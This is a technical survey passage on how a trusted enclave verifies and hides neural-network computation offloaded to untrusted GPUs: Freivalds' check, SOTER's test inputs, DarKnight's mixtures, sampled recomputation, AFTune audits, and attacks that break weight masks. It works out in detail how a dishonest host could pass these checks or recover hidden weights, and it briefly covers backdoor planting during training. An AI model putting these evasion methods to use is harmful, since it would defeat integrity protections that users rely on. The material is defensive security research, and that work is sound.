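The tests are very good at detecting a host that cheats on every input. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model, such as one that uses an 8-bit copy of the weights, its outputs for the test inputs are wrong too, and the enclave stops at the first batch.

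Test inputs are much weaker against a host that alters a single result, and the soundness error has to cover that case. With one test input per real input, the error is 1/2. Adding a second test input only reduces it to 1/3, whereas running Freivalds' check a second time squares its error. To match Slalom's error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ for a single token, the enclave would have to send about a trillion test inputs with it.

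If the host alters one output in every batch, the enclave accepts b/c wrong results on average before it stops the host. That average is 1 with one test per real input and 512 with one test per 512-token prompt. A host that needs only one wrong result can compute honestly after getting it, and later tests will not reveal the earlier change.

If the arithmetic is exact, the enclave always detects any change the host makes to the output for a test input, because it compares all 4,096 numbers with their correct values. With floating-point numbers, it has to allow for rounding errors in the GPU's result and in the test input, which the enclave rounds before sending. These errors are small compared with the roughly 1% change that 8-bit weights cause in the outputs of the down-projection.

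### SOTER's measurements

Shen and colleagues tested SOTER against 10,000 attacks that randomly altered the weights of offloaded operators. SOTER detected every attack, 99.9% of them with fewer than ten test inputs, and never rejected a correct result.

The paper does not state the chance that a single test detects an attack. An even chance would explain the figure, because ten such tests detect an attack with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9%. The formula gives an even chance when the enclave sends one test with each real input and the host alters one of the two outputs. But the attacks in the experiment altered the weights, which the GPU uses for real and test inputs alike, so the first test should have detected almost every attack. Some alterations may have been too small to distinguish from rounding. The experiment measured how quickly SOTER detects a modified model. It did not include hosts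 that alter single results, for which b/(b + c) is a better guide.

The speed tests used an Intel E3-1280 v6 processor with SGX and an NVIDIA 2080 Ti GPU, with one input at a time.

| Model | Total latency | Time for the integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.28 ms | 0.03 ms |
| AlexNet | 2.88 ms | 0.34 ms |
| VGG19 | 45.0 ms | 4.6 ms |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.0 ms | 6.0 ms |
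| ResNet-152 | 153.9 ms | 14.8 ms |
| Transformer for translation | 759.7 ms | 73.8 ms |

The check took about a tenth of the time in every model. The enclave's own computation, which includes the operators that SOTER does not offload, took more than half. For DenseNet and ResNet, the times listed for the separate steps add up to more than the total, by 6% to 8%, so the shares for those two models are approximate.

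Running the whole model in the enclave, as an earlier system called MLCapsule does, took 1.21 to 4.29 times as long as SOTER. SOTER took 1.03 to 1.27 times as long as AegisDNN, which also divides the model between an enclave and a GPU but does not check the GPU's results and leaves some of the weights visible. Shen and colleagues attribute SOTER's extra time over AegisDNN partly to the integrity check and partly to more frequent transfers between the enclave and the GPU.

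### The cost compared with the precomputed check

For the down-projection, combining ten stored inputs takes 10 × 14,336 multiplications and combining their outputs takes 10 × 4,096, for a total of about 184,000. The precomputed check, which uses a secret vector r and the stored product Wr, takes about 37,000 for two repetitions. It also tests the real output, so it works even if the host can tell test inputs from real ones.

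| Method | Multiplications per token | Stored data | Chance of missing one altered result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed check, two repetitions | 36,864 | 0.15 MB | about 1 in a trillion |
| One test input made from ten stored pairs | 184,320 | 0.74 MB | 1 in 2, if the host cannot recognise tests |
| One completely new test input | 58.7 million | none, apart from W | 1 in 2, if the host cannot recognise tests |

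Storing ten pairs per matrix for all 32 blocks of LLaMA-3 8B would take 105 MB, compared with 21 MB for the precomputed check. Preparation also takes longer because the enclave has to run every layer on ten inputs. This takes about 0.12 seconds at the CPU speed that Chen and colleagues list, which hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for hours.

Each test input also adds to the traffic and the GPU's work. In decoding, one test per token doubles the data transferred, but the GPU hardly slows down because it can use each weight it reads for both inputs. In prefill, the GPU's time is roughly proportional to the number of inputs, so 512 tests for a 512-token prompt would nearly double that time.

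Test inputs can require less computation than the precomputed check if the enclave uses very few of them. One test input for a 512-token prompt takes about a hundredth as many multiplications as running the precomputed check twice on every token. That test would still immediately catch a host using an 8-bit copy of the weights, but the host could alter one token's result with a 99.8% chance of avoiding detection.

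### Why SOTER's test inputs are recognisable

The formula b/(b + c) applies only if the host cannot distinguish test inputs from real ones. Shen and colleagues supported this assumption by measuring the distances between randomly chosen test inputs. These distances followed the same bell-shaped distribution as those for normal queries, while a fixed set of test inputs produced a visibly different pattern. However, the random test inputs could still differ from real ones in other statistics.

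In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed that the host can tell SOTER's test inputs from real data. All the test inputs for a layer are combinations of the same ten stored inputs, so they share a structure that real data lack, however random the coefficients are. A host that detects this structure can answer every test correctly and alter any real result, which raises the soundness error from b/(b + c) to 1. The weakness also affects TSQP, and it exists even if the TEE works perfectly, with no bugs or side channels.

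Saini and colleagues also tried two countermeasures, storing more inputs and combining a random subset of them each time. Both delayed the attack, but its success rate still reached 100%. These results come from simulations of SOTER in which the real data followed a normal distribution. Data from an actual language model could change the success rates and times, but it would not remove the weakness, which comes from how SOTER builds its test inputs.

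At least in a large finite field, an enclave can reuse a secret for checking if the host never receives anything computed from it except the decision to accept or reject. The precomputed check meets this condition because it reuses its secret vector r but keeps both r and Wr inside the enclave. SOTER does not, because it gives the host a new combination of its secrets with every test. Saini and colleagues conclude that designers need fast protocols that don't reuse secret material, which is somewhat too broad for integrity checks.

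### Using a new test input every time

The enclave could avoid this weakness by generating each test input independently and using it only once. It would then have to multiply each one by the full matrix to find the correct output. With one test per real input, the enclave would do as much arithmetic as if it had no GPU.

Saini and colleagues measured how much using fresh random vectors slows a related system, which hides the weights of LLaMA-3 8B. The system masks its data with secret random vectors and also needs their products with W. It took 187 seconds to produce the first token after a 128-token prompt with fresh vectors, compared with 3.61 seconds with combinations of ten stored vectors. Across all their tests, fresh vectors were 37 to 55 times slower. Their enclave ran on a single thread and took more than 70 milliseconds to multiply one vector by the down-projection matrix. A server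 CPU that used its full memory bandwidth would need well under a millisecond, so the slowdown could be much smaller on current hardware.

The enclave can also prepare test inputs in advance, while idle. For a 500-token response from LLaMA-3 8B with one test per token, it would run every layer on a batch of 500 random inputs. This would take about 5.8 seconds at 1.2 trillion operations per second. Generating the response inside the enclave would take about 14 seconds, at 28 milliseconds per token. If the enclave stores only the test outputs and regenerates the inputs from a short seed, it needs about 2.8 GB of storage.

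The test inputs must be independent and also resemble the real ones. In the basic loop, the host sees every real input and has computed most of the values from which the enclave derived it, so the host could tell a vector of unrelated random numbers from a real input.

The enclave can solve this by masking the real inputs. In a finite field, adding a uniformly random vector to a real input gives a uniformly random vector. Masked inputs and uniformly random test inputs then have the same distribution, and b/(b + c) holds for any data. But to remove the mask from the result, the enclave needs the product of the mask and W, and it must use a new mask each time. This doubles the preparation time to about 12 seconds for a 500-token response, nearly as long as generating the response inside the enclave. The host could still alter one result with an even chance of escaping detection, so there is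 little reason to do this for a linear layer when the enclave can use the precomputed check.

### Testing a whole model

Test inputs make more sense when the GPU runs the entire model, including the non-linear functions that Freivalds' check cannot cover, and returns only the final answer. The enclave needs only the correct final answer for each test input, which the owner can record before handing over the model.

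It is hard to choose test inputs that reveal small changes in the weights. Most photographs of dogs are so easy to classify that a slightly altered image classifier gives them the same label. Good test inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another, because even a small change in the weights can move the boundary past them.

One early method, called sensitive samples, adds carefully chosen noise to ordinary images. Choosing the noise requires the model's gradients, which show how small changes affect its output, so the test designer needs access to the model's internals. The altered images also have to stay secret. In *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) found that detection dropped sharply when an adversary could recognise these images and train a modified model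 on them.

Their own method, PublicCheck, needs only the model's answers. It makes its tests as follows.

1. It takes an ordinary image and uses a generative model to convert it into a list of numbers that describe its features.
2. It changes one feature little by little until the classifier gives the reconstructed image a different label.
3. It generates many variants close to this point and discards those that look unnatural to people.
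4. It records the original classifier's label for each remaining image.

A user can later check a deployed classifier by sending it a few of these images and comparing the labels it returns with the known ones. If any label differs, the model has changed. Wang and colleagues tested this method, PublicCheck, on models with backdoors planted by several methods and on compressed versions of two standard image classifiers. It detected every modified model within five queries and raised no false alarms.

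These tests show whether the host ran the right model on the test inputs, but not whether it ran that model on any other input. If an enclave mixes 5 tests with 1,000 real images, a host that runs a compressed model on all 1,005 will almost certainly fail. A host that changes the label of one image picked at random escapes detection with probability 1,000/1,005, or about 99.5%.

A provider might also substitute a cheaper model only some of the time, for example when its servers are busy. Suppose it does so for a random 10% of requests, and every test that reaches the cheaper model reveals the substitution. The probability that five tests all miss it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The enclave needs 44 tests to detect it with 99% probability.

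PublicCheck is meant to let anyone verify a model, so it assumes that the adversary may also have the test images. A host that keeps a list of these images can look up the correct labels. PublicCheck can generate new images with little computation, which helps, but an enclave doesn't need to publish its tests. It can keep them secret and use each one only once.

For a language model, a comparable test would be a prompt for which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal scores. An 8-bit copy of the model might then output the other token. But a GPU running the correct model might do the same if it adds numbers in a different order, because a test that is sensitive to small changes in the weights is also sensitive to rounding. The enclave would have to use prompts on which 8-bit weights change the answer but ordinary rounding does not, or have the GPU return the scores and check that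 they are within a tolerance of the known values.

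## Repeating all or part of the computation

To use test inputs, the enclave needs some correct answers beforehand. It can avoid this by having the computation done more than once and comparing the results. Other accelerators can repeat the computation, or the enclave can repeat a random sample of the steps.

### Running everything on several accelerators

For the down-projection, the enclave sends the input x to two GPUs and compares the two sets of 4,096 outputs. If any number differs, at least one GPU is wrong and the enclave stops. With a third GPU, it could accept an answer returned by two of them and continue.

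The enclave does no multiplications, prepares nothing in advance and doesn't need the weights. The method also works for softmax or a whole model, which Freivalds' check cannot cover. But every copy requires a full extra run on a GPU, which is far more work than the precomputed check. With floating-point numbers, the enclave also needs a tolerance when comparing results unless the GPUs add in the same order.

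Replication is very good at detecting accidental errors. Suppose each GPU independently returns a wrong result for one product in a million. Both are then wrong on the same product about once in a trillion products, and the enclave misses the error only if both wrong results are the same. Running the product twice on one GPU is less reliable, because a permanent circuit fault can produce the same wrong number both times. Two GPUs can also share a fault, such as a bug in their software library or a damaged weights file that both loaded.

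A host that controls both GPUs can make the same change to both results, and the enclave will always accept it. Adding more GPUs does not help if the host controls them all. Replication therefore requires at least one honest GPU, while Freivalds' check does not. Renting GPUs from competing companies would make collusion less likely, but the enclave would then have to send the inputs and outputs of every layer over a network.

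### DarKnight's mixtures

*DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) reduces the number of extra runs by combining several inputs. It also hides the inputs from the GPUs, and it works for training as well as inference because it prepares nothing in advance.

For K inputs, the enclave draws a random noise vector u and makes K + 1 mixtures. Each mixture is a sum of the inputs and u, weighted by secret random coefficients, and goes to a different GPU. Because the layer is linear, the GPUs return the same mixtures of the correct outputs. The enclave solves these K + 1 equations for the K results it wants and for uW, which it discards. To check the GPUs, the enclave sends out one more mixture, solves the equations twice, leaving out a different output each time, and compares the solutions.

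For K = 2, the inputs are the two from the earlier example modulo 7, x₁ = (1, 2) and x₂ = (3, 4), whose correct outputs are (4, 4) and (3, 6). The noise is u = (5, 1), and the coefficients are small for readability. The four GPUs receive and return the following:

| GPU | Mixture | Value | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + u | (6, 3) | y₁ = (1, 4) |
| 2 | x₂ + u | (1, 5) | y₂ = (0, 6) |
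| 3 | x₁ + x₂ + u | (2, 0) | y₃ = (4, 3) |
| 4 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3u | (2, 1) | y₄ = (5, 6) |

The enclave can recover the results in two ways:

- without y₄: x₁W = y₃ − y₂ and x₂W = y₃ − y₁
- without y₃: x₁W = y₄ − y₁ − 2y₂ and x₂W = y₄ − 2y₁ − y₂

If all the GPUs are honest, both ways give (4, 4) and (3, 6). Now suppose GPU 2 returns (0, 1) instead of (0, 6).

| Solution | x₁W | x₂W |
|---|---|---|
| Without y₄ | (4, 2) | (3, 6) |
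| Without y₃ | (4, 0) | (3, 4) |

The solutions differ, so the enclave stops. It cannot identify which GPU was wrong, because any three of the four outputs form a solvable set of equations.

### Errors that cancel

Hashemi and colleagues state that, with K′ GPUs, the enclave can detect errors even if K′ − 1 of them return wrong results, which would be three of the four in the example. But some combinations of errors leave the equations consistent. The fourth mixture is the sum of the other three, so correct outputs satisfy y₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃. If the GPUs add errors e₁ to e₄ to their outputs, the two solutions differ by e₁ + e₂ + e₃ − e₄. This difference is never zero if only one GPU is wrong, but errors from two GPUs can cancel. If GPUs 1 and 4 both add 2 to their second number, they return (1, 6) and (5, 1). Both solutions then give (4, 4) for x₁W, which is correct, and (3, 4) for x₂W, which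 is wrong.

The GPUs can do this reliably only if they know how the mixtures are related. DarKnight draws new coefficients for each batch and keeps them in the enclave, so GPUs 1 and 4 have to guess the ratio that makes their errors cancel. DarKnight uses the prime 2²⁵ − 39, so a guess succeeds about once in 34 million attempts. Three colluding GPUs have the same chance, provided the fourth does not show them its mixture. Under that condition, the claim about K′ − 1 GPUs is correct except with this small probability.

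If the GPUs pool all four mixtures, they can calculate the relation between the correct outputs, because the mixtures satisfy the same equation. Three entries from each mixture are usually enough to solve for the coefficients. Wrong results from only two GPUs can then pass the check. The check does not protect against a host that controls the operating system, because such a host can read the memory of every ordinary GPU in the machine. Hashemi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that only some of the GPUs collude, and suggest renting them in different regions or from different cloud providers. Their method needs at least K + M + 1 GPUs to combine K inputs when M GPUs may collude.

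In an earlier paper, also called *DarKnight*, Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2020) sent all the mixtures to a single GPU. That GPU could have worked out the relation and passed the check with false results.

### DarKnight's speed and later coded schemes

Hashemi and colleagues tested DarKnight with Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPUs and an Intel processor whose SGX enclave had 128 MB of memory. On average, DarKnight ran inference 12.5 times as fast as SGX alone, and training 6.5 times as fast. With its integrity check on, it ran VGG16 inference about 13 times as fast as SGX alone and 1.45 times as fast as Slalom with its checks. Slalom was slower partly because it had to fetch and decrypt the stored data it needs to remove its masks.

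These figures apply to that generation of hardware. Mixing more than four inputs slowed DarKnight down because the data no longer fitted into the enclave. The training tests mixed two inputs for three GPUs, which left no extra mixture for the integrity check. Even without this check, DarKnight took 24 to 41 times as long as three unprotected GPUs to train the same models.

For three tokens in the down-projection, DarKnight would have the GPUs compute five products. The enclave would do about 128,000 multiplications per token to make the mixtures and solve the equations twice. This is 3.5 times as many as two repetitions of the precomputed check require, but DarKnight's total includes the multiplications that hide the inputs.

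Several later coded schemes check each machine's result before combining the results, so they no longer rely on inconsistencies among the results to detect wrong ones. In *Adaptive Verifiable Coded Computing* (2021), a trusted server takes the enclave's role and decodes only results that have passed a check. *Verifiable Coded Computation of Multiple Functions* (2022) gives two ways to verify results without waiting for additional machines to respond, one of them based on Freivalds' check.

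Checking first also reduces the number of spare machines the server needs. With coding alone, it needs two spares for every dishonest machine, because it has to find the wrong results as well as replace them. *Distributed Matrix Multiplication with a Smaller Recovery Threshold through Modulo-based Approaches* (2023) uses Freivalds' check to find the wrong results, so the server needs only one spare per dishonest machine. If the server needs 10 correct results and three machines may be dishonest, it needs 13 machines instead of 16.

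### Rechecking a random sample

An enclave that trusts no accelerator can repeat some of the work itself. After the host returns the result of a step, the enclave decides at random, with probability q, whether to recompute it. If the host alters m steps and the enclave decides independently each time, the probability that it misses all of them is

(1 − q)ᵐ.

| Altered steps | Chance of missing all, q = 1% | Chance of missing all, q = 10% |
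|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 224 | 11% | 1 in 18 billion |
| 500 | 0.7% | less than 1 in 10²² |

LLaMA-3 8B multiplies by 224 weight matrices per token. If each product counts as a step and the enclave recomputes q = 1% of steps, a host that uses 8-bit weights throughout has an 11% chance of remaining undetected after one token and almost no chance after three. A host that changes only one product in one answer goes undetected 99% of the time. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the enclave would have to recompute 99.9999% of the steps, so the GPU would save it almost no work.

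Similarly, sampling quickly exposes a GPU whose hardware faults corrupt many products. But when errors are rare, the enclave accepts an average of 99 wrong results before it catches one at q = 1%, so replication is much better at detecting such faults.

Recomputing even 1% of the products takes about 70 million multiplications per token for LLaMA-3 8B, while two repetitions of the precomputed check take 5.2 million and cover every product. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the GPU does arithmetic about 120 times as fast as a CPU during prefill, so it would finish the whole prompt before the enclave had recomputed 1% of it. Recomputing a sample is more useful where the precomputed check does not apply, such as for non-linear steps or in training.

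### Limiting what a missed step can do

In training, the enclave can also limit how much one step changes the model. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, had a GPU compute the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the weights, while an SGX enclave rechecked random steps. They acknowledge that if gradients are unrestricted, an attacker could in theory succeed by altering a single step. Their enclave therefore limits every gradient to a narrow range, so that planting a backdoor requires altering many steps. Training was 2 to 20 times as fast as in SGX alone, with a 99.9% chance of detecting the attacks they tested. In inference, one altered step can change the whole answer, and the enclave has no comparable limit to impose.

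Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, apply sampling to differentially private training, which adds noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. A company might cheat because the noise makes the model less accurate. Their enclave adds the noise itself and rechecks 10% of the GPU's gradient computations in the background. If 50 steps are altered, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. On language tasks, training with this method was 4.4% to 14.9% slower than on an unchecked GPU, while training entirely in the enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long.

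Ge and colleagues say they tolerate fewer than 50 altered steps. In their tests, attackers who altered 50 steps to make the model more accurate gained less than one point on five of six tasks and about 2.3 points on the sixth. This is a reasonable argument for the tolerance if the attacker is a company that only wants a better model, but the tests provide little evidence about attackers with other aims. Ge and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, altered steps that all target one person's data could multiply the loss of privacy by a factor in the hundreds.

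They also limit small errors that a host hides within the tolerance. The enclave adds any small difference it finds when rechecking a step to a running total, and stops if the total exceeds a limit. Since the host does not know which steps the enclave will recheck, this also limits the errors in the other steps, though a larger total error has a 5% chance of going undetected. An enclave could use a similar total for inference, where small errors can build up from layer to layer, but the limit would have to leave room for normal rounding errors.

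### AFTune's audits

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents AFTune, which lets a customer audit fine-tuning and inference afterwards without seeing the weights. The provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary GPUs and later gives a TEE the data needed to repeat selected parts of the computation.

AFTune divides the model into segments of one or more consecutive blocks. For an inference request, an audit has four steps.

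1. While the model runs, the provider stores intermediate results from the boundaries between segments and sends their hashes to the customer.
2. The customer later chooses a segment at random.
3. The TEE loads that segment's weights and its recorded input and output, and checks them against the hashes.
4. It recomputes the segment and compares the result with the recorded output, within a tolerance.

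The hashes prevent the provider from changing its records once it knows which segment the customer has chosen. They do not show that the recorded numbers are correct, so the TEE has to recompute them. The output of one segment is the input of the next, so checking every segment would cover the whole computation. For fine-tuning, each segment also spans several training steps, and the provider records gradients, weights and the optimiser's internal state as well.

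The TEE needs to hold only one segment at a time. Jin and colleagues used an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an Intel server with 16 GB of TEE memory. An inference request to Llama-3.1-8B took 341 milliseconds without AFTune. The overhead of recording and checking depended on segment size.

| Blocks per segment | Added latency | Storage per request | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 seconds |
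| 2 | 9% | 2.09 MB | 8.3 seconds |
| 4 | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 seconds |

Fine-tuning the same model took 18% to 36% longer and required 131 to 201 GB of storage for 2,048 training examples. For Qwen3-14B, the added time was 11% to 28%. Computing hashes on the GPU usually caused most of the delay.

Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting several kinds of cheating during fine-tuning. The following figures are for segments of four blocks and eight training steps, chosen uniformly at random.

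| What the provider does | Share of segments checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces every layer in one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Alters 10% of the weights in one step | 50% | 50.0% |

In the last row, all the changes fit into one segment, so the customer detects them only if it checks that segment. Jin and colleagues note that an attacker does best to change as few segments as possible. They argue that the risk still deters providers, because getting caught once destroys a customer's trust. This is plausible for a provider that wants to save money on every request, but an intruder who needs only one false answer has less to lose. The customer may also have acted on that answer before the audit, whereas an enclave that checks each result before using it can reject a false one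 in time.

Rounding limits the audits too. In bfloat16, rounding differences between the GPU's results and the TEE's were so large that they could hide a change that alters a model's prediction. In 32-bit arithmetic, these differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest harmful change in the tests. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for auditing inference. Moving from 16 to 32 bits doubles the size of the weights, so decoding for one user would take about twice as long.

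## Checking results while the weights stay hidden

Tramèr and Boneh state that Slalom gives the host the model's weights in the clear, and their comparison of designs lists Slalom as not protecting the model from the server. They expect Slalom to beat running everything in the enclave only when the server is allowed to have the model, because it owns the model or the model is public. A company that runs a private model on someone else's machine needs the weights to stay hidden from the GPU that multiplies by them, and it still needs the enclave to detect wrong results.

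Freivalds' check lets the enclave verify results while the weights stay hidden, because it tests whether the host multiplied by a particular matrix, and that matrix can be a disguised version of the weights. The difficulty is finding a disguise that hides the weights and that the enclave can remove with little work.

### The check on masked weights

Let W′ be the masked weights, which the enclave computes from W using a secret it keeps. The precomputed check then works as follows.

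1. Before any input arrives, the enclave sends W′ to the GPU. It draws its secret vector r, computes W′r and stores it.
2. For each token, it sends out the input x, and the host returns y′, which should equal xW′.
3. The enclave compares x·(W′r) with y′·r and stops if they differ.
4. It removes the mask from y′ to get y = xW.

The proof of Freivalds' check holds for any fixed matrix, so a wrong y′ still passes with probability at most 1/|S| per repetition. If W′ is the same size as W, each repetition for the down-projection still takes 18,432 multiplications.

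Shen and colleagues' SOTER uses a very simple mask. It multiplies all the weights of an operator by one secret number and later multiplies the GPU's output by the reciprocal. SOTER checks results with test inputs, but its mask works just as well with Freivalds' check. Another common mask is a permutation, which shuffles the columns of W and therefore the order of the outputs. The table applies both masks to the earlier example modulo 7, with r = (2, 3) and x = (3, 4).

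| | No mask | Scalar mask of 3 | Columns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the host's matrix | (2, 5) and (1, 3) | (6, 1) and (3, 2) | (5, 2) and (3, 1) |
| Product with r, kept in the enclave | (5, 4) | (1, 5) | (2, 2) |
| Correct answer from the host | (3, 6) | (2, 4) | (6, 3) |
| Value on both sides of the test | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| How the enclave unmasks the answer | nothing to do | multiplies by 5 | swaps the numbers back |

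Multiplying by 5 undoes the scalar mask because 3 × 5 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7. Removing either mask gives the correct output, (3, 6). If the host returns (2, 5) instead of (2, 4) under the scalar mask, y′·r is 2·2 + 5·3 = 19, or 5 modulo 7. The other side of the test is still 2, so the enclave stops.

For the down-projection, removing a scalar mask requires 4,096 multiplications per token, while undoing a permutation requires no multiplications. The enclave can also shuffle the rows of W if it shuffles the numbers in x the same way before sending them.

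### Was the right matrix masked?

Passing this test shows that the host multiplied by W′, but not that W′ is a masked copy of the right weights. Suppose a mistake during preparation changes the bottom-right entry of the swapped matrix from 1 to 2, and the enclave computes its stored product from the faulty matrix. An honest GPU then returns (6, 0). Both sides of the test equal 5, so the enclave accepts the answer, and unmasking gives (0, 6) instead of (3, 6).

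Someone trustworthy therefore has to prepare both W′ and the stored products. In SOTER, the enclave does this. It proves its identity to the company's server, receives a decryption key, decrypts the model layer by layer and masks the weights before the GPU receives them. Shen and colleagues assume that the company supplies the correct model. A user who doubts this can have the enclave compare W with a published commitment, as before. The company should include a random value in the hash so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the secret weights.

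The trusted module in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* similarly ties the exact bytes of both matrices to its own records before checking a result. It also permits the check only where the GPU may already see both matrices, because the check does not keep them secret.

The enclave can avoid depending on W′ by testing the result after it removes the mask. It stores Wr, computed from the original weights, and compares x·(Wr) with y·r. In the faulty example, x·(Wr) is 3, but y = (0, 6) gives y·r = 6·3 = 18, or 4 modulo 7, so the enclave detects the mistake. In exact arithmetic, this test is the better choice because it takes the same amount of work and covers the preparation of W′, the GPU's multiplication and the unmasking together.

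### Hiding the weights means hiding the inputs too

In the loop described so far, the enclave sends each layer's input in the clear, which can expose the mask. If the host returns (6, 3) and the enclave then sends (3, 6) to the next layer, the host can see that the mask swapped the columns. Real networks usually apply a non-linear function between layers, but the host knows that function and can often still match the values. Shen and colleagues noticed that, in some arrangements, an observer of the data passing between the enclave and the GPU could similarly work out SOTER's secret numbers, so SOTER masks that data as well.

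No mask can keep a layer's weights secret if the host learns the layer's true inputs and outputs. Each output of the down-projection is a weighted sum with 14,336 unknown weights, so the host can solve for them with 14,336 linearly independent inputs and their outputs. Three 6,000-token prompts could supply that many.

The enclave can hide each input x by adding a random mask u, as Slalom does. The host returns (x + u)W′, and the enclave checks this product, subtracts uW′, and removes the mask on the weights. But the enclave needs a new u for every token, and computing uW′ takes as much work as computing the layer itself.

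Maverick reduces this work for public weights. Merbaum and colleagues build each u by combining about 155 secretly chosen columns of a fixed public matrix. The products of all the matrix's columns with W are computed in advance, so the verifier only combines the products for the chosen columns. For the down-projection, that takes about 635,000 multiplications, roughly 90 times fewer than computing the layer takes. The input is then hidden only if nobody can tell such combinations from random vectors. This is a version of learning parity with noise, a standard cryptographic assumption.

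Merbaum and colleagues also prove that if a protocol hides inputs but does not reliably detect errors, the verifier can make it reliable by adding a sound check. They describe an extension of Maverick that hides the matrix as well. The owner of the matrix has to do the preparation privately, so the extension is most useful when many requests share one preparation. An enclave can do the preparation privately, but it is slow. For a matrix with 67 million weights, preparing the data for input masks alone took 17 seconds on one thread. At that rate, LLaMA-3 8B would take about half an hour, not counting any extra work to hide the weights.

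### Why cheap masks fail

Attackers have broken several published masks, so the hard part of this problem is the masking, not the check.

If the enclave added a uniformly random matrix R to W in a finite field, the host could learn nothing about W from the sum. But to unmask a result, the enclave would have to compute xR and subtract it. For the down-projection, computing xR takes 58.7 million multiplications per token, the same as computing the layer. Practical masks therefore have a simple structure that lets the enclave remove them with less computation, and attackers can look for that structure. Attackers also have plenty of time, because an enclave would normally keep the same masked weights W′ for many requests. Replacing them for LLaMA-3 8B means sending 14 GB to the GPU, which takes about a second at 15 GB/s.

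A scalar mask is especially weak because it leaves the ratio between any two weights unchanged. Slalom's weights are small integers in its field, so the host could try all 17 million possible factors and keep those that turn every masked entry back into a small integer.

Scaling each column separately and shuffling the columns is not much better if the private model started as a public one. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so each column, seen as an arrow, still points in nearly the same direction as the matching column of the public model. Scaling changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. The attacker can therefore match the columns by direction and undo the shuffle. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, ArrowMatch, that works this way.

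The ArrowMatch paper proposed a stronger mask, ArrowCloak, which scales each column, adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each, and then shuffles the columns. To remove the mask, the enclave computes x·v once per token and subtracts the right multiple of it from each output. For the down-projection, this takes about 22,500 multiplications, including the rescaling.

Liu and colleagues broke this mask too. Because every column contains some multiple of the same vector, the masked matrix has a pattern that standard linear algebra can find and remove. Their attack needs only the public model and the masked weights. In tests on six model-task combinations, it matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly, and the reconstructed classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs.

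Using more secret vectors made the attack less effective. For the language model BERT-base, agreement with the original fell from 95.53% with 64 vectors to 48.05% with 512. But many of BERT-base's matrices are only 768 by 768. Removing a 512-vector mask from one of these takes about 786,000 multiplications, more than the 590,000 needed to compute the layer directly.

These attacks rely on a public starting model, so they do not apply directly to a model that a company trained from scratch and never released. Other attacks do not need a public model. The one in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* recovers secret permutations by exploiting the reuse of a small set of precomputed input masks. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the general trade-off in *SLIM*: masking schemes with security guarantees are slow because the GPU has to exchange data with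 the TEE so often, while the fast schemes are insecure.

### What acceptance or rejection reveals

The host can usually tell whether the enclave accepted an answer, because the enclave either continues or stops. If this signal depended on the weights or the mask, checking would leak information about them.

In exact arithmetic, it does not. Suppose the host adds an error e to the correct answer, so that y′ = xW′ + e. The difference between the two sides of the test is then

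y′·r − x·(W′r) = e·r.

The input and the weights cancel, so the outcome depends only on r and the error, which the host chose. The signal therefore reveals no more than it does with unmasked weights. An honest host learns nothing from it, and a dishonest host learns very little about r.

Testing after unmasking doesn't change this for the two simple masks. With the scalar mask of 3, the difference becomes 5 times e·r, which is zero exactly when e·r is zero. With a permutation, the test in effect uses a shuffled r. A vector of independent random numbers drawn from the same set has the same distribution after shuffling, so the outcome gives no information about the permutation.

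When the check has a tolerance, whether a result passes can depend on the mask. No published attack demonstrates this, but it follows from the formula for the Gaussian check. Suppose the enclave multiplies each column of W by its own secret factor and tests the result after unmasking. The host adds an error of twice the tolerance to one output. If the factor for that column is 1, unmasking leaves the error unchanged, and a single test accepts it 38% of the time. If the factor is 4, unmasking shrinks the error to half the tolerance, and the test accepts it 95% of the time. The host could estimate the factors by repeating this a few dozen times for each column.

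Drawing a new r after every rejection does not prevent this, because the acceptance rate depends on the factor and not on any particular r. The enclave can prevent it by testing the masked product instead, a test that does not use the factors. The host already knows the masked weights and, in this version of the test, everything else except r.

Testing the masked product has two disadvantages. First, the same tolerance permits larger errors in columns with small factors. If a factor is 0.1, unmasking makes an accepted error ten times as large. The host does not know which columns have small factors, but it could try several. Second, the test no longer detects mistakes in preparing W′, so the enclave has to check W′ separately when it loads the model.

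### Systems that hide the weights

MOSAIC, published in July 2026, hides both the inputs and the weights from the untrusted GPUs that do the multiplication, but it does not check their results. A trusted GPU does the masking. According to Merbaum and colleagues, the secrecy depends on two related assumptions, learning parity with noise and learning with errors, both of which say that linear equations containing random noise are hard to solve. MOSAIC's outputs are therefore slightly inexact, and the protocol has a small chance of giving a wrong result even when every GPU follows it.

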